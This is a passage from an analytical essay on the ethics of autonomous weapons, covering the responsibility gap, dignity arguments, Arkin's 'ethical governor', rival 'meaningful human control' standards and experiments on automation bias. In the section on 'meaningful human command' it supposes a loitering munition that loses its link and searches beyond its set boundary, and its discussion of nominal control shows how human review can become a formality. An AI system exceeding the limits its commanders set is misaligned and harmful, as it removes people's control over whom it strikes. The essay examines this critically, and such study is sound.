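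His argument is about later machines, which would act on something like their own desires and values and revise them through experience. He compares them to child soldiers, who have enough independence to escape their commander's control but not enough understanding to deserve full blame. His argument is hard to answer for weapons of that kind, but a recogniser with fixed parameters is not one of them, even though nobody can explain its scores.

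One can also accept that some deaths will have no culprit and deny that this makes the weapon unethical. A bridge built to a sound standard may still collapse in a freak storm, and most people would call this an accident without concluding that bridges are immoral. Somebody was responsible for setting the standard and somebody else for meeting it. A state could likewise set a maximum rate of wrong strikes for its munitions. Developers would answer for a weapon that exceeded the rate, and officers for using it outside the conditions in which it was tested. The remaining wrong strikes would be accidents, and Sparrow allows for accidents in war. He objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find a responsible person.

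People who cross a bridge, however, benefit from it and can press their own government for a stricter standard. The lorry driver bears the risk of a foreign army's munition, gets nothing from it and has no say in the permitted rate. Civilians near an artillery target are in the same position, so this complaint is about war in general more than about autonomy. It is still a good reason not to let the army that wants the weapon set the limit alone. A limit is also of little use unless testers can verify that the weapon meets it, which is difficult for rare failures.

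Sparrow's claim that relatives deserve a reason is the part of his argument that applies best to today's learned weapons. The officer can explain why the munition was over that road, but the recogniser may be too opaque for anyone to explain the lorry's score. Heyns suggests fitting the weapons with recorders and reviewing the footage after every lethal strike. That would help investigators find out what happened, but it wouldn't make the score easier to explain.

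The responsibility gap argument applies mainly to machine-learning systems, and it is strongest for those that keep learning after deployment. States have not agreed on whether the gap exists. The UN summary of the 2019 talks records "divergent views".

### Dignity

The dignity argument concerns the way a person dies rather than who answers for it afterwards. Asaro and Heyns both defend versions of it, which share these steps:

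1. Every person's life has a value that an attacker must take into account, and this includes enemy soldiers.
2. Taking it into account means that someone capable of understanding that value considers the decision to kill.
3. A machine cannot understand it.
4. Leaving the decision to a machine therefore wrongs the person killed, even if the law allowed the killing.

Human Rights Watch makes the same case in a report on autonomous weapons and human rights. It argues that these weapons would reduce people to data points, and that machines cannot respect the value of a life because they are not living beings.

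Heyns is sometimes quoted as calling such killing an "affront to human dignity". The wording cited in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), another post on the ICRC's blog, concerns police work, where the rules on killing are stricter than in war. But in his report to the Human Rights Council, he extends the idea to armed conflict, writing that a human being "somewhere" has to decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost.

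Critics answer that ordinary weapons do not understand the value of life either. An artillery shell kills whoever is standing where it lands, and the gunners may never see them. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tried to distinguish autonomous weapons from accepted ones by the attitude they convey towards enemy soldiers. A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction illusory.

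Defenders have a good answer about artillery. A person has already decided where and when to fire, so no decision is left to the shell. With the loitering munition, a person has decided only that it may attack radar vehicles, and its software selects the vehicle, and therefore the crew.

Mines are harder for defenders of the dignity argument, because no one decides who will step on a mine. They can reply that mines are wrong for the same reason, as Heyns and Sparrow both do. Heyns counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons why states banned landmines. But the 1997 treaty bans only anti-personnel mines, not anti-tank mines, which kill the crew of whatever heavy vehicle passes over them without anyone having considered that crew. The loitering munition is more like an anti-tank mine, since it attacks a military vehicle and kills the people inside as a result. Someone who thinks the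 munition violates the crew's dignity should probably say the same of anti-tank mines.

The wrong must lie in what the people behind the machine have failed to do, not simply in the machine's failure to understand, since a shell understands nothing either and its use can be acceptable. The argument then depends on how specifically those people must consider the people who may be killed. An officer can think seriously about the crews of whatever radars are in the search area, accept that some of them will die, and launch the weapon. This may satisfy Heyns's demand for a human decision "somewhere", but it would not satisfy Asaro, who requires an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake in each use of force.

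People can also fail to meet Asaro's standard. A gunner who has ten seconds to respond, or an analyst who approves a long list of targets, may give the victims no real thought. Asaro accepts this and argues that a human who lacks time, training or information may be no better than an automaton. He thinks armies should improve the conditions in which people decide rather than use poor human decisions as an excuse to automate.

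Another version of the argument is that a killing is wrong unless the killer acts for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes this view to Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, and rejects both it and Sparrow's responsibility gap. One difficulty is that soldiers often kill for bad reasons. If a soldier shoots a lawful target out of hatred, the motive may be ugly, but the target is still lawful. It is also not obvious that being killed by a hateful soldier is better for the victim than being killed by a machine.

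Dignity arguments apply to every autonomous weapon, whether or not it uses machine learning. If anything, the complaint that these weapons reduce people to data points fits weapons with simple rules better. A weapon that fires at anything above a certain temperature represents a person by one number, whereas a learned recogniser uses thousands.

### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law better

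Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine could do better. As Asaro describes the proposal, engineers would translate the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints in a program. An "ethical governor" would check each planned action against these constraints and block any that violated them.

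In a hypothetical example, the governor might check before every strike whether a hospital stands within 200 metres, whether the expected civilian harm exceeds the commander's limit, and whether the target has surrendered. If any of these were true, the weapon would not fire. These checks resemble the safety trips on the X-62A, but they enforce legal limits instead of the airframe's limits.

A machine has no life to protect, so, unlike the Patriot crew, it can wait. Much of Arkin's case depends on this rather than on the machine's intelligence. Heyns describes a soldier who meets an unknown person and shoots at once out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. Heyns also grants that robots would not torture civilians unless somebody programmed them to, and that they do not rape.

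If such machines did spare civilians, an army might even have a duty to use them, just as some human-rights groups have argued that armies with precise bombs should use them instead of cruder ones. Schmitt and Thurnher use this point to argue against a ban, because a state that has given up autonomous weapons may lawfully use the weapons it still has, even when an autonomous weapon would have killed fewer civilians. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), another paper for the CCW talks, also discusses better compliance.

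The governor's weak point is the information it relies on. A rule against shooting people who have surrendered is easy to write, but applying it involves the harder task of recognising surrender, which Heyns doubts robots could do reliably. If the recogniser mislabels a hospital as a barracks, the governor will follow its rules correctly but treat the hospital as a barracks.

Asaro replies instead that remote control already takes frightened soldiers out of danger and leaves a person to decide. If software identifies civilians better than people do, it can advise the operator without having the power to fire. This is convincing when the operator has a working link and enough time, but not when jamming cuts the link or twenty missiles arrive within a minute. In those cases the army has to choose between an autonomous weapon, a cruder one and no attack.

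Looking only at deaths per attack or per war can also mislead. Heyns warns that states may fight more readily if they risk no soldiers of their own. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths in each war by 40 percent but states fought twice as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by 20 percent. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing becomes routine for the people who use the weapons and erodes their moral restraint. Both predictions are plausible, but a good result in a recognition test could not confirm or refute either.

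### A perfectly accurate weapon

Suppose that engineers removed every error. This might mean that the munition never mistook another object for a radar vehicle. It might also mean that the munition never carried out an unlawful strike of any kind, so that it also held fire when the crew surrendered or when a reasonable commander would find the expected civilian harm excessive. Perfect lawfulness may not have as clear a meaning as perfect recognition, since reasonable commanders disagree about what is excessive, but imagining it helps to separate the arguments.

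Even if the munition recognised its targets perfectly, most of the legal argument would still apply, because it would still strike a radar vehicle beside an occupied house. If its attacks were always lawful, the practical worry about out-of-date judgements would disappear, and an officer could reasonably launch it over a village. Only Asaro's stricter reading of the law would still apply, because it requires human deliberation as well as lawful results. He says explicitly that no automated process, however good, should start a lethal attack without human review.

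A perfectly lawful munition would largely close the responsibility gap. It would not kill the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example or cause any other war crime, so there would be no crime to hold anyone responsible for. The officer would have intended or accepted the remaining deaths and could fairly answer for them.

The dignity argument would apply even to autonomous weapons that could "make no errors in outcomes", as Human Rights Watch says in a report quoted by Common Dreams. Heyns asks whether it is inherently wrong to let a weapon decide whom to kill, even if it obeys the law and saves lives on average. He adds that if it is, nothing else could justify using the weapon.

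Heyns also fears that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never show more restraint than the law requires. The law permits an attack on a radar crew but rarely demands one. A pilot who sees that the crew are teenage conscripts asleep beside their vehicle might spare them, which would break no rule of war, but a weapon that attacks whenever the law permits would kill them.

An argument can still hold in the thought experiment but be too weak to settle the matter. Suppose that human crews kill one civilian in every ten attacks on radars and the perfect weapon kills none. Over a hundred attacks, requiring a human decision would lead to ten civilian deaths so that somebody could first consider the deaths of the radar crews. Where the link works, Asaro's arrangement avoids this choice because the weapon can advise and a person can decide. Where it doesn't, a defender of dignity has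 to hold that the enemy crews' claim to human consideration takes priority over the lives of the ten civilians. That is very hard to accept when the target is a military radar, but easier for weapons that target individual people, because the machine then chooses who dies.

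## Meaningful human control and the rival standards

People who want a human to judge every attack usually call for "meaningful human control". Under this standard, humans must have enough real influence over an attack to secure lawful judgement and responsibility. Even its supporters disagree about what it requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree only that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

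### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" is about five years older than the first "human-centred" military documents. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, used it in April 2013 in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. A minister had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence had accepted in a 2011 doctrine note that an unmanned aircraft might one day fire based on its own sensors. The Ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the system could properly assess the principles of the law of war. Article 36 wanted the government to resolve the ambiguity by committing to meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

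Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, soon used similar language, telling the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. By the first CCW talks on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme.

Some accounts confuse the order of events. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, first credit the concept to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose paper appeared in 2018, and mention Article 36's earlier use only later. The mistake is understandable, since much of the work of defining the phrase came after 2013 and the two philosophers did an important part of it. One rival standard, the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", dates from November 2012 and is slightly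 older than the phrase.

Article 36 listed some minimum requirements for meaningful human control but did not offer a finished definition. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that a human always sets some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, but that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control".

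Article 36 (2016) later reduced the case for the standard to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, is not really in control. The word "meaningful" sets the required level of control somewhere above what that person has.

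What the human is supposed to control also matters. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people had started to drop the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control". Without them, the phrase could refer to control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. A navy can control a gun in the sense of maintaining it and being able to switch it off, without anyone judging individual shots.

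Article 36 focused on attacks because the law of war attaches the commander's duties to them. One attack can involve several targets, but it needs some limits in space and time. If an army could call a week-long hunt across a province a single attack, one officer's approval at the start would cover everything the machines hit that week. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would gradually broaden the concept of an attack in this way, until human legal judgement meant very little.

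### Informed decisions and tested weapons

An American attempt to define the standard began with weapons that armed forces already use. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, studied current practice alongside the statements of campaigners, and identified three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
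- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre hold that a person can have meaningful control while depending on machines for every piece of information. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide, and another computer steers the missile.

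They derived these components partly from existing practice, so existing practice will tend to satisfy the components. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, was open about this in a statement to the CCW talks. It said that the components helped to explain how people control present weapons, and it took no position on whether states should adopt the concept (CNAS, 2015).

Horowitz and Scharre also identify a disagreement about what the standard is for. On one view, it is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. On the other, it is an additional requirement, and a weapon that fails it should be illegal even if an army could use it in compliance with every other rule. The imaginary munition that never carries out an unlawful strike would meet the standard on the first view but could still fail it on the second. Horowitz and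 Scharre lean towards the first view, since they say meaningful human control should focus on helping to ensure compliance with international law.

### Tracking and tracing

Liu and Xu explain that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Control in this sense depends on what a person would do if the facts were different. A driver on an empty road is in control because the driver would brake if a child ran out.

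The two philosophers extended this idea to people and machines working together and set two conditions. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on system design, the *tracking* condition requires the human-machine system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

One way to test a weapon for tracking is to change the facts and ask whether its behaviour would change too. Suppose a family walks up to the radar vehicle just before the loitering munition dives. An officer who saw them would have a reason to hold fire, but the recogniser has no output for a family, so the munition would dive anyway. An operator watching the video over a working link could call off the strike. The munition and its operator together would then track this reason, though the software alone could not.

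A system can also follow an immediate instruction but miss its purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a system as tracking "proximal" reasons perfectly while failing to track "distal" ones. The munition does this if it keeps searching for a radar after headquarters has cancelled the air raid that was the reason for the order.

The *tracing* condition, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* states it, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands its capabilities and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for its conduct. Suppose an engineer knows the recogniser's error rates but has no say in where the army sends it, while the officer who launches it believes it never mistakes a lorry for a radar. Neither meets the condition. If the officer learns the test results and their limits,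 the condition is probably met, even if nobody can explain why a particular lorry scored 0.93.

The tracing condition can be lenient, because the person who satisfies it need not be near the battlefield. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the philosophers designed their account for systems involving many people, only some of whom need to meet the conditions.

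Tracking is more demanding than anything in Horowitz and Scharre's list. They consider what the operator knew when deciding to use the weapon, whereas tracking also concerns what would happen if the facts changed afterwards. No weapon responds to every relevant reason (a rifle bullet does not change course when its target surrenders), so somebody has to decide which reasons a weapon must track, and how reliably. *Meaningful human control* describes tracking and tracing as high-level requirements and notes that designers still lacked a general account of the properties that would satisfy them.

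### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and the human role

In a joint 2020 report, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC took a more practical approach, grouping the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon under three headings. A force can limit the weapon itself, for example by restricting its target types, search area and operating time. It can control the surroundings by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out with fences and warnings. It can also give people a role during the operation, such as watching the weapon and stepping in when necessary.

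A force can make up for weakness in one element of control with strength in another. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes an artillery shell that releases a warhead over a chosen area. Its sensors search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon attacks the first match. The commander cannot intervene after launch, and a tractor or a school bus might give off similar heat. Control therefore depends almost entirely on the commander knowing what is in a small area for a short time.

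If the shell's sensors search a circle 200 metres across for 30 seconds, the loitering munition searches an area about 3,000 times as large for 80 times as long. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time always reduce predictability and therefore control. It accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land.

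### The American and British standards

The Pentagon's standard refers to "appropriate" human judgement rather than control. An officer who studies the map and launches the munition has exercised judgement, even if nobody can influence the munition afterwards. The word "appropriate" also sets no fixed minimum, so much depends on the senior officials who review new designs.

Britain's 2022 standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", was similarly flexible at first. That September, a member of the House of Lords asked how officers would know what was acceptable. In *Autonomous Weapons*, Goldie (2022) replied that officials were still working on "further elaboration" of the concept.

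In February 2024, the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* explained "context" and "involvement" more fully. "Context" covers matters such as the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks if it does not work as intended. Fighting at sea or high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than fighting in a crowded city. "Involvement" covers every point, from design to use, at which qualified people exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit the system.

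Involvement alone is a weak requirement. A person who labels training photographs, for example, influences how the recogniser behaves but does not control the strike. The government responded by making involvement a means to human control. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024) turned this into an internal rule, which grounds policy in "meaningful human control" exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. A footnote adds that the involvement must achieve meaningful control over the "operation and effects of the autonomous system".

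More than a decade after Article 36 criticised it, the Ministry had adopted the group's phrase "meaningful human control", but without the words "over individual attacks". British policy also still allows control through preset parameters, which Article 36 had called insufficient on their own. Article 36 and the Ministry could therefore use the same phrase and reach opposite conclusions about the loitering munition.

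The government refused, however, to define autonomous weapons, because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the basis for a ban. It also objected that a definition based on what a system could do might cover systems whose safeguards prevent them from ever acting autonomously. The same objection applies to the CCW group's capability-based characterisation of September 2026.

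### Three weapons under six standards

Two existing kinds of weapon make useful comparisons with the loitering munition, because neither needs machine learning.

The first is a ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (2014) that many countries use human-supervised defences with automatic modes. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers six kilometres in 20 seconds. For the comparison, suppose the ship is on the open sea, its crew switches on the automatic mode when an attack seems likely, and an officer watches the gun and can stop it.

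The other is an anti-vehicle mine under an ordinary road, which may destroy a tank tomorrow or a bus in three years. The soldier who buries it fully understands how it works.

The table applies each standard to these weapons and to the munition, which searches 100 square kilometres for 40 minutes without anyone watching. The verdicts are inferences from the standards, and supporters of a standard might dispute some of them.

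| Standard | Ship's gun | Anti-vehicle mine | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's control over individual attacks | Passes, if the crew activates it for a particular threat | Fails | Fails |
| Informed decision, enough information, tested weapon | Passes | Fails, because nobody can know who will drive past | Depends on the tests and on what the officer knows about the area |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes on the open sea | Fails tracking, passes tracing | Fails tracking, can pass tracing |
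| Limits on weapon, surroundings and human role | Passes | Fails | Clear limits on the weapon, weak ones elsewhere |
| American "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Passes | Outside the directive, which exempts mines | Can pass |
| British meaningful control through context-appropriate involvement | Passes | Probably outside the policy, which concerns AI | Can pass, if preset limits count as meaningful control |

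All six standards accept the gun, although nobody approves its individual shots. The crew knows what it is defending against and roughly what else is nearby, and the gun's targets are missiles with nobody on board. The verdict depends on where the gun is used. Near a busy airport, a passenger jet might nearly match the gun's rule for an incoming missile, and the crew would have far more to consider than it could in 20 seconds.

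People can completely understand a weapon and still not control its effects. An engineer can predict exactly how much weight will set off a mine, but no one can predict who will trigger it. Proposals to make learned recognisers easier to explain would therefore not ensure human control on their own. A munition whose every score could be perfectly explained would still attack a radar vehicle with a family beside it.

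A force could fence off the road, post warnings and fit the mine with a timer that disarms it after a day. The mine would then meet SIPRI and the ICRC's approach more easily, because the force would have much better control over the mine's surroundings and how long it stays active. Article 36 might still object that nobody considers the particular vehicle.

The standards differ most on the loitering munition. They disagree mainly about whether an officer can exercise control by approving a class of targets in a place, without considering the particular target. Article 36's 2016 paper comes close to ruling this out, since it argues that a human must make a legal judgement about an attack on a specific objective at that time. The American standard allows it, and so does the British one if the Ministry judges the limits tight enough.

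Stricter limits would reduce the disagreement. If the officer confines the munition to four square kilometres of freshly surveyed, empty forest for ten minutes, the munition is less likely to encounter a reason to hold fire that it cannot recognise. It is then much like the sensor-equipped shell, which Article 36 discusses, but does not endorse, as an example of how people exercise control today. The recogniser would still need good test results for that kind of forest.

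### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" without a clear definition. States might think they had solved a problem when they had only agreed on a term. Liu and Xu report that the United States has also criticised the concept as subjective and ambiguous.

Article 36 replies that critics who focus on the word "meaningful" miss the point, because words such as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" leave open the same question of how much control is needed. It prefers "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests human meaning instead of an administrative procedure. The CCW's own experts seem to have accepted that the problem affects both sides. In a 2018 passage quoted in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), they wrote that "human judgment" also needed clarification.

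A vague standard can also rule out clear cases. The law of war forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, yet everyone would agree that it forbids destroying a full hospital to kill one sentry. Similarly, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on lacks meaningful control on any serious reading of the phrase. The definitions also have a good deal in common. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace the concept, list four recurring elements:

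- Operators have training and clear information.
- They have a way to intervene, and enough time to use it.
- The system is predictable and thoroughly tested.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to disposal.

So the phrase has some content, but it needs more detail to work well as a rule. An officer planning a 40-minute search needs to know whether 40 minutes is too long. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes assessing each weapon by time, geography and discernment. Two armies using a test like this would at least argue about the same criteria, even if they set different limits.

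One weakness of "appropriate" as a standard is that an official can decide that the appropriate level of human judgement in some context is very low. It is harder to describe a very low level of control as meaningful. Although the wording differs only slightly, requiring "meaningful" control shifts the burden of argument onto the army that wants to use the weapon.

### Does it demand more than artillery does?

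A gunner cannot steer or recall an ordinary shell, and often cannot see the target. Critics can say that if armies accept artillery, it is unfair to reject loitering munitions on the grounds that nobody can intervene after launch.

The comparison is fair and a good argument against any standard that always requires a human to be able to stop the weapon, but most of the definitions do not require this. Article 36 says only that a system operating for a longer time *may* need some capacity for intervention. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* suggests judging control over a projectile by how long a decision takes to have its effect and what could go wrong in the meantime. This measure applies to old and new weapons alike.

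A shell usually does well by this measure. If it takes 40 seconds to reach a chosen point, the gunner's information is only 40 seconds older at impact than at firing. The shell may miss, but it does not search for another target. The munition, by contrast, can strike 40 minutes after launch, anywhere in an area the size of Paris.

Artillery can fail the same control standard as the mine under the road. If a battery shells a road junction through the night with no one observing the junction, the gunners know little about who is there by morning. Supporters of the standard should accept that it rules out this practice too, because it would be odd to hold a new weapon to a rule and excuse an old one that does the same thing.

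### Would "command" be better?

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They define control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They think it is paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict them so that an operator can control them in this way. Such control also fails when an enemy jams the link between operator and system.

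Their alternative comes from mission command, a philosophy in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them work out how. If the subordinate were a machine, the commander would remain responsible for the mission, and the unit's training, doctrine and controls would replace constant supervision.

Their worked example is an uncrewed ambulance rather than a weapon. A commander sends it to hospital with an unconscious soldier. It must stay concealed and report back with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves the decision.

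This seems sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the soldier and the commander had set the limit partly for the soldier's sake. It would be alarming if a weapon made the equivalent decision. Suppose the loitering munition finds no radar in its 100 square kilometres, loses its link, and searches another seven because the commander's intent was to destroy a radar. The officer may have drawn the boundary to keep the munition away from a village. If the munition strikes a vehicle in the village, later approval cannot undo the harm.

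Armies give human subordinates this kind of discretion because they trust them and can punish them for abusing it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines, but argue that people can develop confidence in a system through testing and training. Such confidence may justify letting a machine choose its own route, but it is a weak reason to let a weapon exceed the limits on whom it may attack.

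Hepworth and colleagues' criticism of meaningful human control is strongest against versions that require a permanent link. It is much weaker against Horowitz and Scharre's version, whose three components can all be in place before launch. Part of the disagreement comes from how Hepworth and colleagues define the concept they reject.

Devitt (2023), who introduced the term "meaningful human command", presents command as a way of understanding control, so the term need not imply replacing control. Devitt wanted commanders to write "advance control directives" that set out what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations. These are modelled on the directives in which patients record which treatments they may receive if they can no longer speak. A directive never to leave an area is a control measure, whatever it is called, provided that the weapon cannot override it.

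### Would certification be better?

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed "meaningful human certification" in 2019. She thinks having a person in charge of each attack is a poor guarantee of safety, because people make many mistakes under pressure. She would put more weight on proving, before anyone uses a weapon, that it performs well enough.

The ship's gun is the example that best supports her argument. If a sailor has 20 seconds to approve shots at several missiles, the approval adds little, and the quality of the gun matters far more. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) even treats the work of engineers and legal reviewers as human control "by design". Engineers make the weapon reliable and predictable, and reviewers can restrict its use or attach conditions that become part of training and rules of engagement.

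But certification replaces only some of a commander's judgement. Suppose a certificate states that the recogniser wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles in open woodland by day. An officer still has to decide whether today's search area matches those conditions, how many civilian vehicles are in it, and whether destroying a radar is worth the risk to civilians. The evidence for the certificate will also be hard to collect, because ruling out rare failures takes thousands of independent trials.

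Certification should therefore be part of a standard of control. Horowitz and Scharre already include it by requiring a tested weapon and trained operators. An army that dropped the other two components of their standard would know how often its weapon makes mistakes, but nobody would be responsible for judging whether a particular attack should go ahead.

### An aim and a condition

British policy contains both a human-centred principle and a control standard, and the 2024 rule still keeps them separate. Developers can conscientiously assess a system's effects on people and still approve a weapon that nobody controls once it is in the air, if they think its benefits are large enough. The requirement of meaningful human control could prevent that approval.

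Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as one practical way to achieve human-centred AI. They are right if "human-centred" means that people make the most important decisions. If it means that AI benefits people, human control may help or hinder, depending on whether people or machines make fewer mistakes.

A human-centred policy states an aim, which an army can pursue well or badly, whereas a control standard sets a condition that a weapon can fail. Suppose the army enlarges the munition's search area from 4 square kilometres to 100 and then to 10,000, and extends the search from ten minutes to a month. The army can call the weapon human-centred at every stage, because its own pilots are still out of danger. But at some point the officer no longer knows enough about where the munition will strike to have meaningful control over the attack. Lawyers may disagree about whether that happens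 at 20 square kilometres or 200, but a month-long search of 10,000 square kilometres fails the control standard.

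## When a human approves an attack without controlling it

Suppose the army takes the recogniser out of the loitering munition and installs it in an operations room. The software now marks possible radar vehicles on a screen, and no weapon flies until an officer clicks "approve". This puts a human in the loop, which is what many people mean when they ask for human control. The officer may still have little influence over the attack if they have only seconds for each vehicle, see only the image on the screen, or cannot refuse without getting into trouble. Control is *nominal* when a human formally approves an attack but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

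The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that European researchers drew up with 49 specialists, distinguishes genuine human agency from nominal agency. Under its definition, people exercise agency if they can understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used. All three are necessary. An officer who knows the recogniser well and has ten minutes to think still lacks control if the commander overrules every refusal.

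### How reviewers lose control

Suppose the software nominates 80 targets an hour and two officers share the work. Working without a break, they have 90 seconds for each target, or 45 if both must agree on every strike. In that time they have to study the image, find out who is nearby and judge whether the expected harm is excessive. If a proper check takes ten minutes, two officers can complete only 12 an hour, and the army needs 14 officers to keep up with the software, even if only one checks each target. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, warn that time pressure can make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful".

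Even when people have enough time to check, they may not use it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more of these errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A likely reason is boredom. If 99 in 100 nominations are right, an officer who reviews 40 an hour meets a wrong one about every two and a half hours and finds nothing in between. A more accurate recogniser can therefore make the human review worse, although the two together may still make fewer mistakes.

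Even a careful officer can judge only what appears on the screen. War on the Rocks distinguishes a "triage trap" from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the alternatives and shows a single "best" target. Suppose a drone takes three pictures of a vehicle. Two score above 0.90, and the third, which clearly shows a crane, scores 0.40. If the software displays only the highest-scoring picture, the officer could study it for an hour and still approve a strike on a crane lorry.

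People may also check less because they think the machine has already checked. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, a 2026 editorial, lists "responsibility shift" among the effects of autonomous systems, along with fading skills and misplaced trust. If the officer in the operations room assumes that the software has compared each vehicle with a map of civilian sites, and the software's developers assume that the officer does this, nobody makes the comparison.

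### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. Their subjects were about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten harder ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each round. In most rounds, the subject then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

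Subjects changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their subjects got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so much of this switching may have been reasonable.

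In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where subjects could work out the right answer from the picture and a guide. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0 percent, but these rounds include many where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

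Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably misleading. For cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, roughly the number of all easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would be counted as having rejected good advice.

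Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Their subjects, 135 people from a university sample and 423 recruited online, were not soldiers either. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the subject had to remember which kind it was. A robot gave its opinion, and the subject could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had said it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random.

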